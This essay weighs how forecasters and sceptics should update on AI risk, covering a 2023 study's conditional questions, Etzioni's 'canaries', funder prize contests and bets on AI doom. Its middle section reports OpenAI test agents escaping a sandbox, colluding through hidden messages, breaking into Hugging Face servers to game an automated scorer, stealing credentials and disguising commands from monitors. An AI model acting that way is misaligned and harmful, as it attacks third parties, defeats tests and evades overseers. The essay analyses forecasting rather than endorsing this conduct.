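| Event by 2030 | Chance sceptics gave it | Their risk estimate if it happens | Status in December 2026 | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gather resources and evade deactivation | 1% | 1% | Partly met | METR or a similar evaluator |
| A developer tries to disable a $10 million system after it seeks power | 5% | 0.2% | Disputed | Nobody named |
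| AI sways an election on its own | 0.3% | 1% | Unmet by the 2026 incidents | Nobody named |
| AI causes two disasters, the second much larger | 0.25% | 1.3% | Unmet by the 2026 incidents | A panel of researchers at the study's funder |
| Superforecasters put the risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | Open until a survey in 2030 | The superforecasters |

### What the agents did

In July 2026, an intruder got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to SC Media UK's *Hugging Face 'attacker' revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*, the intruder was a group of OpenAI's agents that had escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment.

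OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one for internal use only, could find and exploit security weaknesses. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. In its technical report, OpenAI called the models' actions unintended and "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations".

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account at another service. On 19 July, agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) adds that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems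 during testing.

OpenAI invited outside investigators to study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

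Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks because of an error in the test. They began looking for a way to trick the automatic scorer into passing them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Agents joined even though they had recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some collected information for the others at the risk of failing their own tasks. At least one refused to take part because it judged the plan malicious. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents successfully disguised some of their own commands, always on a small scale.

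OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, which excluded the later break-in to its own systems, and it could remove non-public information from what they published. They had so much material to read that they had to leave much of it to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

### Replication, resources and deactivation

The first question in the table is whether METR, or a project with similar aims, will conclude that the most advanced models can make detailed, workable plans for copying themselves without human help, obtain the resources they need, and successfully resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment. The evaluator must observe all three abilities in real conditions or a close simulation, and it sets its own standard for what counts as effective. If evaluators disagree, a panel of experts will work out what most of them believe.

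METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came before the July attack, is the nearest thing to a verdict. It assessed whether agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security measures. It expected robustness to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

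The July attack is strong evidence that agents can obtain resources, since the agents in it took passwords and gained control of real servers. It is weaker evidence that agents can copy themselves, because Wijk and colleagues describe them recruiting other agents that OpenAI had already started.

The evidence that agents can resist being shut down is weaker still. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended, and the investigators couldn't establish why. No account of the attack describes the agents defeating a determined attempt to switch them off. Sabin reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to be stopped. That is a failure of supervision, but it doesn't show that the agents could have resisted a shutdown.

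What the question describes has partly happened, but METR has not announced the finding that would settle it. METR also depends on the companies it assesses. In the February exercise, any company could withdraw without the public knowing, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it thought neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. These conditions would more likely lead METR to understate what it found than to exaggerate the danger, which a sceptic might suspect an evaluator of doing.

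Partial evidence also matters to concerned participants, who had expected to be reassured if evaluators had not found these abilities by the end of 2030. Their median estimate would then fall from 25% to about 23%. The study predicted that this question would bring the two groups closer together mainly by lowering the concerned group's estimate, which now looks less likely.

### A developer disabling its own system

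The second question is whether a developer tries to disable or destroy an AI system, voluntarily or on a regulator's orders, after the system shows at least one of seven kinds of power-seeking behaviour. The system must have cost at least $10 million to develop, which is hardly in doubt for a leading laboratory's most capable models. One of the seven behaviours is hacking without human direction, which the OpenAI agents clearly did. Others include taking over a large amount of computing power and getting round the developer's attempts to restrict the system.

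The answer therefore depends on what "disable" means. OpenAI paused some work on its models and delayed the release of its Astra model while it reviewed its safety practices. The answer is arguably yes if stopping a model's agents or suspending work on it is enough, but the reported measures fall short if the developer has to retire the model permanently. This was one of the questions that participants answered in about ten minutes, and its wording doesn't name anyone to decide what counts.

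A ruling would have little effect on sceptics in any case. They had said that a clear "yes" would raise their median estimate from 0.1% to 0.2%. A sceptic who now doubles a very low estimate is updating as the group predicted, even if the change looks small to someone whose estimate is 25%.

A related question was whether a significant example of power-seeking would appear in the form of "sustained deception of human experts". The agents' disguised commands don't clearly qualify, because they were aimed at an automatic scorer and the investigators found them.

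### Elections, disasters and superforecasters

The election question requires a finding that an AI changed or heavily influenced a democratic result "autonomously and intentionally". A campaign that used AI to write propaganda or fake a candidate's voice wouldn't count, because people would have directed it. The 2026 incidents involved cybersecurity tests and don't bear on this question. The wording doesn't specify who must make the finding, which could be a court, an election authority or a group of academics.

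The full wording of the disaster question doesn't require any deaths, although people often summarise it as two events in which AI kills growing numbers of people. The first event must kill at least 10,000 people or do at least $1 billion of damage within three days. The second must follow within three years and kill at least 100,000 or do at least $10 billion of damage. Falls in share prices don't count as damage, but a faulty AI system that stopped payments across a continent could meet the first threshold without hurting anyone.

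The reported harm in the OpenAI incidents was stolen data and access, with no deaths or damage approaching $1 billion. A disaster in which people misused AI could count, for example if terrorists used it to build a far more dangerous biological weapon than they could have made without it. More than 80% of a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, would have to agree that the event would not have met the thresholds without AI advances made after 2022.

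Nobody can settle the last question in the table until the superforecasters from the 2022 tournament are surveyed again in 2030. In 2022, their median for extinction was 0.38%. The superforecasters on the institute's 2026 panel answered different questions, so their forecasts can't replace the 2030 survey. The sceptics' median risk estimate would rise to 1% if their peers in that survey reached 5%, and fall to 0.02% if they did not. Another question that mattered to sceptics is whether 20 of the most accurate superforecasters will give at least a 90% chance that a technology capable of causing human extinction will exist by 2100.

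### How people read the incidents

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has long worried about AI risk, called the incident "exactly what has been predicted" in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026). He thought readers would have dismissed the same events in a short story as too obvious. He said the agents showed instrumental convergence by seeking knowledge and abilities useful beyond their immediate task. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, concluded that nobody has good ways to understand or oversee large groups of agents. His colleague Ajeya Cotra published a list of the findings that surprised her.

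OpenAI also treated the incident as serious, calling it a "warning shot" (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*). The term had a much stricter meaning in the 2023 study, where it covered only events that killed more than 10,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage within three days.

None of these reactions included probabilities of catastrophe from both before and after the incident. The person who said "exactly what has been predicted" was crediting a theory, and may already have been so worried that their estimate hardly changed. Several forecasters shortened their timelines in autumn 2026, but that is a separate matter.

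Finding out what the sceptics in the 2023 study now think is even harder, because they took part under aliases. Only a new survey of the same people could show whether the sceptics whom the study calls "James", "Gus" and "Blake" have changed their estimates as they said they would.

A sceptic could read OpenAI's account as showing that the agents were badly trained tools in a badly designed test, and that engineers can fix both problems. The company had turned off safeguards, and it says that the ones it uses for its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists difficult tasks "without a safe exit" as one explanation. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for succeeding by unintended methods.

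Worried readers can accept all of those facts. Hundreds of agents broke into another company's computers just to pass a test. A sceptic can take comfort that the goal was ordinary and came from people. But the same fact alarms worried readers, because the theory of instrumental convergence was always about ordinary goals.

### Tests met only technically

Rosenberg and colleagues foresaw this difficulty and credited the point to a commenter, Alex Lawsen. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, people who think AI is probably dangerous may picture a system holding out against a powerful government, while people who doubt it may picture a minor fault that barely fits the question's wording. Each group then gives a conditional forecast for the case it has in mind.

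A forecast of this kind is an average over all the events that would count as a "yes". In an invented example, a sceptic now at 0.1% would stay there after a harmless "yes" but go to 0.6% after an alarming one. The sceptic thinks a "yes" has an 80% chance of being harmless, so forecasts 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 0.6% = 0.2%. A concerned person now at 20% would also stay there after a harmless "yes" but go to 30% after an alarming one. This person gives a harmless "yes" only a 20% chance, so forecasts 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 30% = 28%.

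If the answer then turns out to be a harmless "yes", and both agree that it was harmless, neither changes their estimate. Both had said they would, but neither has cheated. If they disagree about whether it was harmless, the concerned person's estimate rises to 30% while the sceptic's stays at 0.1%, and they end up further apart than they started.

Some participants complained about this at the time. One question asked whether there would be four peer-reviewed examples of AI systems showing instrumental convergence. Wesley, a concerned participant, replied that the answer depended entirely on what counted as an example and who was judging, which made the forecast "essentially meaningless". Gus, a sceptic, had already reviewed one paper that claimed to show it. In both the concerned and sceptical groups, the median participant said the answer wouldn't change their estimate at all.

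People can also change the scenario they imagine as they think longer. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on the question about two disasters, their median estimate of existential catastrophe if the disasters happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a more detailed version, the median was 17%, lower than their estimate without any disaster. Individual answers to the detailed version ranged from 6% to 90%. Some participants had probably imagined the disasters as proof that AI was uncontrollable, and others as a shock that would make governments act.

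Readers raised a similar problem when the study came out in 2024. One asked what an AI would have to do to evade deactivation. It might only have to keep paid-for copies running with several cloud companies, so that losing one didn't matter. Or it might have to break into well-protected private computing centres and survive there, which would take a team of human engineers. The reader thought the second task far harder than anything else in the question. The official wording, that the AI can "successfully resist attempts to shut them down", covers both.

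Better investigations after an incident could remove some of this uncertainty. METR has called for independent inquiries into serious misbehaviour by AI agents. According to the technology news site The Decoder, investigators would examine whether an agent took active steps to deceive people, whether copies of a model colluded, whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedy dealt with the cause. The answers would help a sceptic and a worried person agree on whether the case was harmless or alarming. METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take months.

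### Whether James was being reasonable

James was the only sceptic in the 2023 study who said that an AI shown to be able to replicate, gather resources and evade shutdown was unlikely to cause disaster. He gave five reasons: the AI might barely have these abilities, it might never use them outside a test, using them would not necessarily harm anyone, people would respond by improving safeguards, and the AI might still be unable to improve itself.

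His first reason has held up well. METR's finding that agents could start small rogue deployments but not robust ones is close to "yes, but only barely". The second has weakened, because agents did use some of these abilities against real companies, although nobody reported them copying themselves across the internet. Whether the third holds depends on the kind of harm, since the agents violated other people's property and privacy but nobody reported physical injuries. On the fifth, agents that share techniques with one another have not improved the underlying model by doing so.

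The record on James's fourth reason is mixed. After the agents broke into another company, OpenAI delayed a product, brought in outsiders and announced tighter security, and Alabama's attorney general demanded documents. But OpenAI had missed earlier chances to respond. About a month before the alert of 27 June, an internal team had seen an agent using the improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission.

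In James's defence, he gave these reasons three years before the event, whereas Kahneman's adversaries found their excuses after losing. Several of James's reasons also concern steps in the case for catastrophe that a finding about replication would not settle. Concerned participants made similar allowances. Zoe, for example, thought a positive finding would leave her a little less worried, because it would show that evaluators were good enough to catch the problem. Blake, a sceptic whose estimate was 0.2%, had said that a "yes" would raise it only to 0.22%, so a small reaction from him would be consistent with that.

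The case against James is that his reasons could be used to dismiss any warning. The first example of any dangerous ability is likely to be weak, so a sceptic can dismiss every early warning with "only barely". If people's response to a warning always cancels out the danger it reveals, no warning can raise the estimate of risk. In 2023, sceptics such as Gus also complained that the worried side offered "thought experiments not evidence", and one sceptic listed testing and security among the reasons for confidence. Now there is a real case, and it began inside a company's own security testing. A sceptic who asked for evidence and responds to it only by asking for a larger case should at least say how large that case would have to be.

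James's objections were fair reasons to expect a small change in his estimate. Using them to justify no change at all would be evasive, because two of them relied on factual claims that events in the summer of 2026 cast doubt on. Agents went beyond the test environment, and the people in charge were slow to react. A sceptic who had relied on either claim should now be somewhat more worried, even if METR never announces the finding that the question requires.

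## Warning signs and prices for a changed mind, published in advance

The sceptics in the 2023 study were anonymous, but others have published, under their own names, what would change their minds. One well-known sceptic listed the warning signs that would mean the danger was no longer remote. Two charitable funders, both already worried about AI, offered money for arguments that would change their estimates.

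Writers who list warning signs often call them canaries, after the caged birds that collapsed from bad air in mines before people noticed anything wrong. *Agreement on AGI canary signals* (2023), a blog post on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), describes choosing a canary as a step towards making one's view falsifiable.

### Etzioni's four canaries

By 2020, Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, had argued for years that fears of an AI takeover were overblown. He had once surveyed AI researchers to show that they agreed with him. A reply in MIT Technology Review, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the survey didn't address the argument of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In a 2020 interview with Stanford HAI, *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?*, Etzioni said he was tired of speculation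 on both sides and wanted something more empirical.

His answer was an article in MIT Technology Review in early 2020, "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization". A critic reprinted it in full, with objections between the paragraphs, as *Response to Oren Etzioni*. Etzioni ruled out victories at games such as Go, because human teams had framed the problem and designed the solution. He also ruled out the full Turing test, in which a person can't tell a computer from a human in conversation, because a machine that passed it would already have reached human level. That left four canaries:

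| Canary | What Etzioni asked for | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The automatic formulation of learning problems | AI that works out what to learn and sets up the task itself | Partly fallen |
| Self-driving cars | Human-level driving | Disputed |
| AI doctors | The abilities of human doctors across a wide range of tasks | Not fallen |
| Limited versions of the Turing test | A substantive dialogue on a rich topic | Fallen |

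The last warning sign is the easiest to judge. Etzioni told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large and asked what to do, but Alexa couldn't answer. Such questions, called Winograd schemas, test whether a machine can tell what "it" refers to. A reader of the critic's reply pointed out that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had already raised the best score for such models from 63% to 71%, against about 92% for people. Today's chatbots answer these questions easily and can discuss almost any subject at length.

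John Etchemendy, who interviewed Etzioni for Stanford, doubted that a conversation of limited length could prove much, since a program might just be good at misleading people. Etzioni agreed that the Turing test as usually run measures human gullibility, and said he would start a proper one with the SAT, the American university entrance exam, including the essay. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 1,410 out of 1,600 on the SAT without the essay, so the progress in language wasn't only in fooling people.

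Whether the first canary has fallen depends on how much of the work the AI must start by itself. Etzioni told Etchemendy that it would fall when a program could choose something it wanted to learn, label the data and write the loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. AI agents can now do much of this once a researcher gives them an aim, and Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that AI is speeding up research and could set off a runaway loop. But Etzioni's human example was a teenager with a personal motive, who wants to drive to be independent of their parents. People at AI companies still choose most of the aims for AI agents. Even the critic agreed in 2020 that this canary would probably survive another ten years.

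Waymo has carried members of the public in driverless cars since 2020 and now operates in several American cities, within areas it has chosen. Etzioni supported using such limited self-driving cars as soon as they reduced accidents, but said the canary would fall only when cars drove as well as people. He didn't say how to measure that, so even if a company cited its crash record as evidence, a sceptic could object that there are roads its cars don't use.

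Etzioni's AI doctor would interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues. AI systems can take a medical history and suggest a diagnosis, but none does the whole job of a human doctor. Etzioni described an ability, but the public can see only whether regulators and hospitals let AI use it, a problem the other warning signs mostly lack. Caution about liability could delay approval, and therefore the warning, for years after the AI was good enough.

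### What the list committed him to

Etzioni told Etchemendy that if the warning signs he called canaries appeared, AI would be "a lot closer than we thought", and that if they didn't, the danger would stay hypothetical, decades or even centuries away. His list is therefore about timelines and doesn't address doubts about AI's goals or people's ability to control it.

He also gave no probabilities, unlike the participants in the 2023 study, who assigned them to their red flags. But he wrote that until the canaries started dying, it was right to compare worry about evil AI with worry about overpopulation on Mars. Because he treated living canaries as a reason for calm, his reasoning commits him to at least a little more concern when one dies. One canary is now dead and another is in doubt, so he can no longer rely on the list to call the worry premature.

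The critic's main objection was to Etzioni's promise that a fallen canary would leave "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. The critic asked why there would be ample time if the canaries show that human-level AI is near, and compared Etzioni's advice to cutting a public health agency's budget until a local epidemic has started. Later forecasts also imply very different amounts of warning from the same canary. If the conversation canary fell with ChatGPT in late 2022, it came about five years before superintelligent AI, assuming that arrives in 2027, as the experts in Croxton's headline say it could. If the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right about 2050, it came almost three decades before AGI.

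The list has also changed over time. In Xconomy's *Etzioni on A.I. Hype, Reality, Lifesaving Potential, and More* (2017), Etzioni named two canaries, a much better understanding of language and good results on standardised tests. His institute was building a program called Aristo to take school science exams. In September 2019 it announced that Aristo had scored over 90% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in an eighth-grade exam. The list he published a few months later didn't include standardised tests. He may have had a good reason, perhaps having learned that a program can pass an exam without understanding much, but he doesn't give one in the 2020 article. He does call the list "illustrative rather than comprehensive", which leaves room to add or remove canaries. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) summarises the list sympathetically, but mentions only three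 canaries and leaves out the doctors.

Etzioni gave his last recorded verdict in October 2020, when he told Etchemendy that the canaries "haven't yet fallen". In August 2026, in his GeekWire column, *Etzioni on AI*, he agreed with Bill Gates that AI is displacing young workers first. This fits his old view that unemployment deserved more attention than extinction. In October, in the same column, Etzioni (2026) described a debate with Max Tegmark, the MIT professor whose book *Life 3.0* he had criticised in the 2020 article. They disagreed over whether the OpenAI agents' escape that summer was a case of rogue AI or human error, but agreed that companies can't regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

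Etzioni does agree on that with somebody he calls a "doomer", but the agreement is about policy, and a person can support tighter controls at almost any estimate of the risk. Critics online can remind him of his canaries, the warning signs he set out, but nobody has the authority to make him judge whether they have appeared.

### Deriving the signs from a map

The critic complained that Etzioni had relied on intuition to decide which technologies would come first. A year after his article, Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, then at research centres on catastrophic risk in Oxford and Cambridge, published *Artificial Canaries* (2021), which proposed a more systematic way to choose. In their method, experts identify milestones on the way to some transformative kind of AI, then together draw a causal graph with an arrow from each milestone to the ones it helps to bring about. A milestone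 with many outgoing arrows makes a good canary, or early warning sign, because reaching it brings many others closer.

To take an invented example, suppose the experts agree that an AI needs a reliable long-term memory before it can run a laboratory, manage a company or keep up a fraud for months. Memory then has three arrows leading out of it, and a breakthrough in memory gives earlier warning than any of the three achievements that depend on it. Etzioni's doctors and cars would sit near the far end of such a map because they need many abilities at once, and an AI that had those abilities would have little further to go. The critic made much the same point about doctors, who have to combine many different skills.

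Cremer and Whittlestone worked through two examples, one on AI applications that could undermine democracy and one on progress towards high-level machine intelligence. The first goes beyond Etzioni's list by including signs of harm as well as ability. In *Artificial Canaries*, they call their method a prototype and say that others had used the canary metaphor before, but nobody had described in detail how to identify the warning signs.

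The map is only as accurate as the experts' beliefs about what depends on what. Language models became better at translation, programming and exams at roughly the same time, largely through more training of the same kind. If abilities arrive together, a sign that experts placed early on the map may give little warning. The proposal also has a different purpose from Etzioni's. Cremer and Whittlestone want governments and the public to know what to monitor so that they can regulate in time. The people who help draw the map do not promise to change their minds if a warning sign appears.

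### The Future Fund's offer

Anyone who offers a prize for changing their mind has to specify how large the change must be. In September 2022 the Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for work that moved its probabilities about AI past stated thresholds. Beckstead, who led the fund, explained that AI was one of its top priorities and that the fund might be wasting hundreds of millions of dollars if its assumptions were wrong.

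| Claim | Current estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it will cause extinction or drastically limit humanity's future | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

By AGI, Beckstead meant AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or that transformed the world as profoundly as such AI would. Because the questions were separate, a sceptic could dispute the danger without disputing the timeline. The fund also promised $200,000 for the best new reference work on a question and another $200,000 for the best critique, whether or not they moved anyone past a threshold. At least six entries would win a prize.

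The prizes for sceptics and pessimists were equal, but sceptics could win $1.5 million with a much weaker argument, if an argument's strength is measured by how much it changes the odds. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an estimate of 15% means odds of 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.18. To bring the estimate down to 3%, where the odds are about 0.03, a sceptic had to divide the odds by 5.7. To bring it up to 75%, where the odds are 3, a pessimist had to multiply them by 17.

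The fund made the offer to test whether it had missed something. Some people say experts could easily explain what is wrong with predictions about advanced AI but can't be bothered, and Beckstead hoped large prizes would show whether this was true. A canary tests a belief against an event, whereas the fund was asking for new reasoning about facts anybody could already look up. If nobody won, the result would be hard to interpret, because there might be no good counterargument or the judges might be unable to recognise one.

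The judges had a stake in the outcome. According to a footnote, the probabilities were Beckstead's own and not necessarily the rest of the team's. The fund's decisions were final, and it wouldn't explain individual refusals. Beckstead acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit to a mistake, so he arranged for a panel of superforecasters to review some of the entries independently. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused an entrant one of the largest prizes, the fund would pay that entrant at least $200,000.

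This was a better safeguard than most public promises have, but it might not have worked well for sceptics. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at only 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. That question was narrower than Beckstead's, but a panel with similar views might have started below the 3% that sceptics were trying to reach, and a sceptical essay could then have done little to persuade it. The panel would also have had to guess how far the same essay should shift somebody who started at 15%.

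The offer was never tested, because FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, seven weeks after the announcement and six weeks before the deadline. The Future Fund's team resigned, and Beckstead wrote in a personal update that the prizes would very probably go unpaid. By then some entrants had published their work. The AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page lists Katja Grace's counterarguments to the basic case for AI risk, and an essay in which Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that AI won't take over the world through superior long-range strategy. The fund never judged either, so it isn't known whether they would have changed Beckstead's 15% estimate.

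### Open Philanthropy's contest

Ten days after the bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy, another large funder of AI safety work, said it would hold its own contest. Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, wrote that work posted since 23 September would be eligible, so people could still enter essays they had begun for the Future Fund. The contest opened in March 2023 with six prizes worth $225,000 in total, less than half of a single $500,000 prize from the Future Fund.

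The new contest had no thresholds. Entrants could address the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, loss of control over it would cause an existential catastrophe. Open Philanthropy (2023) published only the range of its judges' estimates, about 10% to 45% on the first question and 5% to 50% on the second. The judges were employees, and Open Philanthropy kept their names secret so that entrants wouldn't tailor their essays to one person's beliefs. Two thirds of the marks were for uncovering considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and the other third for clarifying concepts. An essay could count as informative even if it changed no estimates, for example by identifying a crux that deserved more research.

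*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) names six winners from a field of 135 entries. Most of the winners argued for less worry or longer timelines. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow shared a first prize for an argument from financial markets. People who expect to be very rich soon, or dead, have little reason to save, so interest rates should be high if investors expect transformative AI. They weren't high, which suggested that investors didn't expect it within 30 years. Quintin Pope won the other first prize for rejecting an analogy with human evolution, which some people use to argue that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its safety training.

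David Wheaton won a second prize for arguing that AI has less than a 1% chance of being deceptive by default, that is, of behaving well in training to hide other goals. Zach Freitas-Groff won the other second prize for using broad classes of comparable past events to estimate the risk. Michael Cohen and Alex Bates won the third prizes. Cohen thinks AI that learns by imitating people is probably safe, and Bates examined how uncertainty about each step in the case for catastrophe affects the overall probability.

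Schukraft's announcement doesn't report that any judge's probability moved. Given the marking scheme, at least one judge probably changed an estimate, but the judges rejected some of the winners' conclusions and rewarded some of those essays for stating them clearly. The judges' names were secret and their starting estimates were given only as a range, so nobody outside could check whether any had moved. Open Philanthropy could have published each judge's estimate before and after the contest without revealing any names. The contest also had no outside panel like the Future Fund's superforecasters. Unlike in a bet, neither funder stood to lose money if it was wrong about AI.

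Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute a separate $75,000 for its report on the 2022 tournament, calling the report the best recent challenge to its views on AI. The award was for evidence that careful forecasters disagreed with Open Philanthropy, and it didn't require anyone there to say how much that disagreement should count. In December 2022, before the contest opened, Open Philanthropy had recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's future research, and some of the institute's later findings support the sceptics. Outsiders can verify those grants, but what the judges came to believe remains private.

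## Bets between sceptics and their opponents

Unlike the two charitable funders, people who bet on AI lose something if they are wrong, and they have to agree on a date and a way to decide who won. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, bets publicly on his opinions, and in 2017 he could claim a perfect record. Three of his bets are about AI, either whether it will end the world or whether it will pass his exams.

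### Betting on the end of the world

If someone bets on human extinction and wins, nobody will be left to pay them. Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky solved this problem by having Caplan, the sceptic, pay first. Caplan (2017) announced that January that he had sent Yudkowsky $100. If AI hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation.

Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* sets out the terms, which Yudkowsky wrote. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth. He also wins if somebody in control of an AI deliberately uses it to end the world, but not if somebody simply builds one and turns it loose. A third party acceptable to both would settle any ambiguity. Yudkowsky also agreed not to claim that the world had really ended and a deceptive AI was hiding the fact. These terms are much clearer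 than those of most warning signs, but they cover only the most extreme outcome, so Caplan would still win if AI killed nine tenths of humanity.

The bet works more like a loan than a test of how likely each man thinks doom is. Doubling money in 13 years requires a return of about 5.5% a year, and Caplan called the bet primarily one that interest rates, after inflation, would stay below 5.5%. At that rate, he could have doubled his $100 elsewhere.

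Caplan's opinion of the danger hardly matters to his side of the deal. If he had invested the $100 instead, he would lose that too if the world ended, so he needs to compare the bet with the investment only in futures where he survives. Someone who thought doom quite likely could accept the same terms, as long as he expected his investments to earn less than 5.5%. Caplan made a similar point when he said he would have bet at the same odds against the world ending from any cause, because he couldn't collect in any of those cases.

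Yudkowsky's side depends more on what he believes, but also on how much he wants money now. Let *p* be his probability that AI ends the world before 2030, and *r* the yearly rate at which he discounts later money. If he spends the $100 before the end, the bet is worth taking when

2 × (1 − *p*) < (1 + *r*)¹³

If a dollar in 2030 matters to him as much as a dollar in 2017, the bet is worth taking only if *p* is above 50%. If he discounts later money by 4% a year, the threshold drops to about 17%. At 5.5%, he could accept while thinking there was no danger. So an outsider who doesn't know his discount rate, *r*, learns very little about *p* from his acceptance. With $100 at stake, he may not have worked it out in this much detail. He asked Caplan to tell readers that he strongly preferred the world not to be destroyed and was trying to exploit Caplan's talent for winning bets.

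The bet also doesn't show why Caplan thinks the danger is remote. The year before, Yudkowsky had listed the steps of his argument and asked which ones Caplan denied. Caplan (2016) accepted that AIs aren't "automatically nice", so his scepticism didn't depend on machines meaning well. Collecting his $200 will not show whether he was right about any particular step.

### Grilo, Colbourn and the price of a loan

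*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a larger bet on the same pattern that is due sooner. Vasco Grilo had given 78% of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety work, but had come to think the money would do more good for farm animals. Greg Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and would bring about a 90% chance of doom. Grilo paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for American inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. The bet has no judge and doesn't seem to need one. The payment is due in January 2028.

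Grilo put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year, but the bet would have made sense for him even if he had thought the risk was much higher. Shares have historically returned about 5% a year after inflation, so his €10,000 might have grown to €12,000 over the term of the bet. The bet would pay €20,000, so it was worth making if he could expect to get at least 60% of that. The main doubt was whether Colbourn would pay, and Grilo expected to get about 90% of the potential benefit.

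Colbourn thought there was about a 50% chance that he would never have to repay, so his expected repayment was €10,000, the same amount PauseAI had received. Repaying double after three years and eight months is equivalent to paying about 21% interest a year, and several readers told him he was overpaying. One pointed out that he could borrow €10,000, give it to PauseAI and repay about €15,000 four years later. If the world ended, he wouldn't have to repay that loan either. Once an ordinary loan is available, Colbourn's view of the danger affects whether he should borrow, but he should still borrow from whoever charges least.

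Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, and that loans secured on his cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year and could become more expensive. His main reasons for betting, though, were that he thought a donation to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than one twice as large in 2028, and that he wanted to show he meant what he said. Another reader thought it slightly harmful to present a losing bet as a statement of belief when the real benefit was publicity. That objection has some force because, although Colbourn is plainly very worried, a campaigner who put the risk at 20% might have made the same bet for the same reasons.

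Sceptics also have to worry about repayment. One reader argued that someone who is almost certain of doom, and thinks money could slightly improve humanity's chances, has good reason to spend everything and face the embarrassment of defaulting only if everyone survives. If so, sceptics run the greatest risk of not being repaid when they bet with the opponents who are most certain of doom. Grilo answered that the world would probably look about as dangerous in 2027 as it did in 2024, so Colbourn would have no new reason to default. Colbourn said that the danger had been created by people grabbing short-term gains at everybody else's expense.

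Guaranteeing repayment would reassure the sceptic but remove the other side's reason to bet. Colbourn was willing to bet up to $250,000 and looked into using his house as security, but was told that such a contract probably couldn't be enforced. He could have locked up the repayment in advance, but Yudkowsky objected that a worried person who does this gains nothing, because the whole attraction of the bet is having more to spend before the catastrophe.

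Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports that he has since bet with Colbourn also, paying him $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here on 1 January 2030. Caplan argued that AI has advanced much faster since 2017 than most people expected, so doomers should be even more confident now that he will lose. But Colbourn's terms are also worse than Yudkowsky's, because he must repay double in less than four years, which works out at more than 19% a year rather than 5.5%. Someone who discounts later money by 4% a year would accept only if they put the chance of doom by 2030 above about 42%, compared with 17% for the original 13-year bet. A short bet is better evidence of a pessimist's beliefs, because impatience explains less of the decision to accept it.

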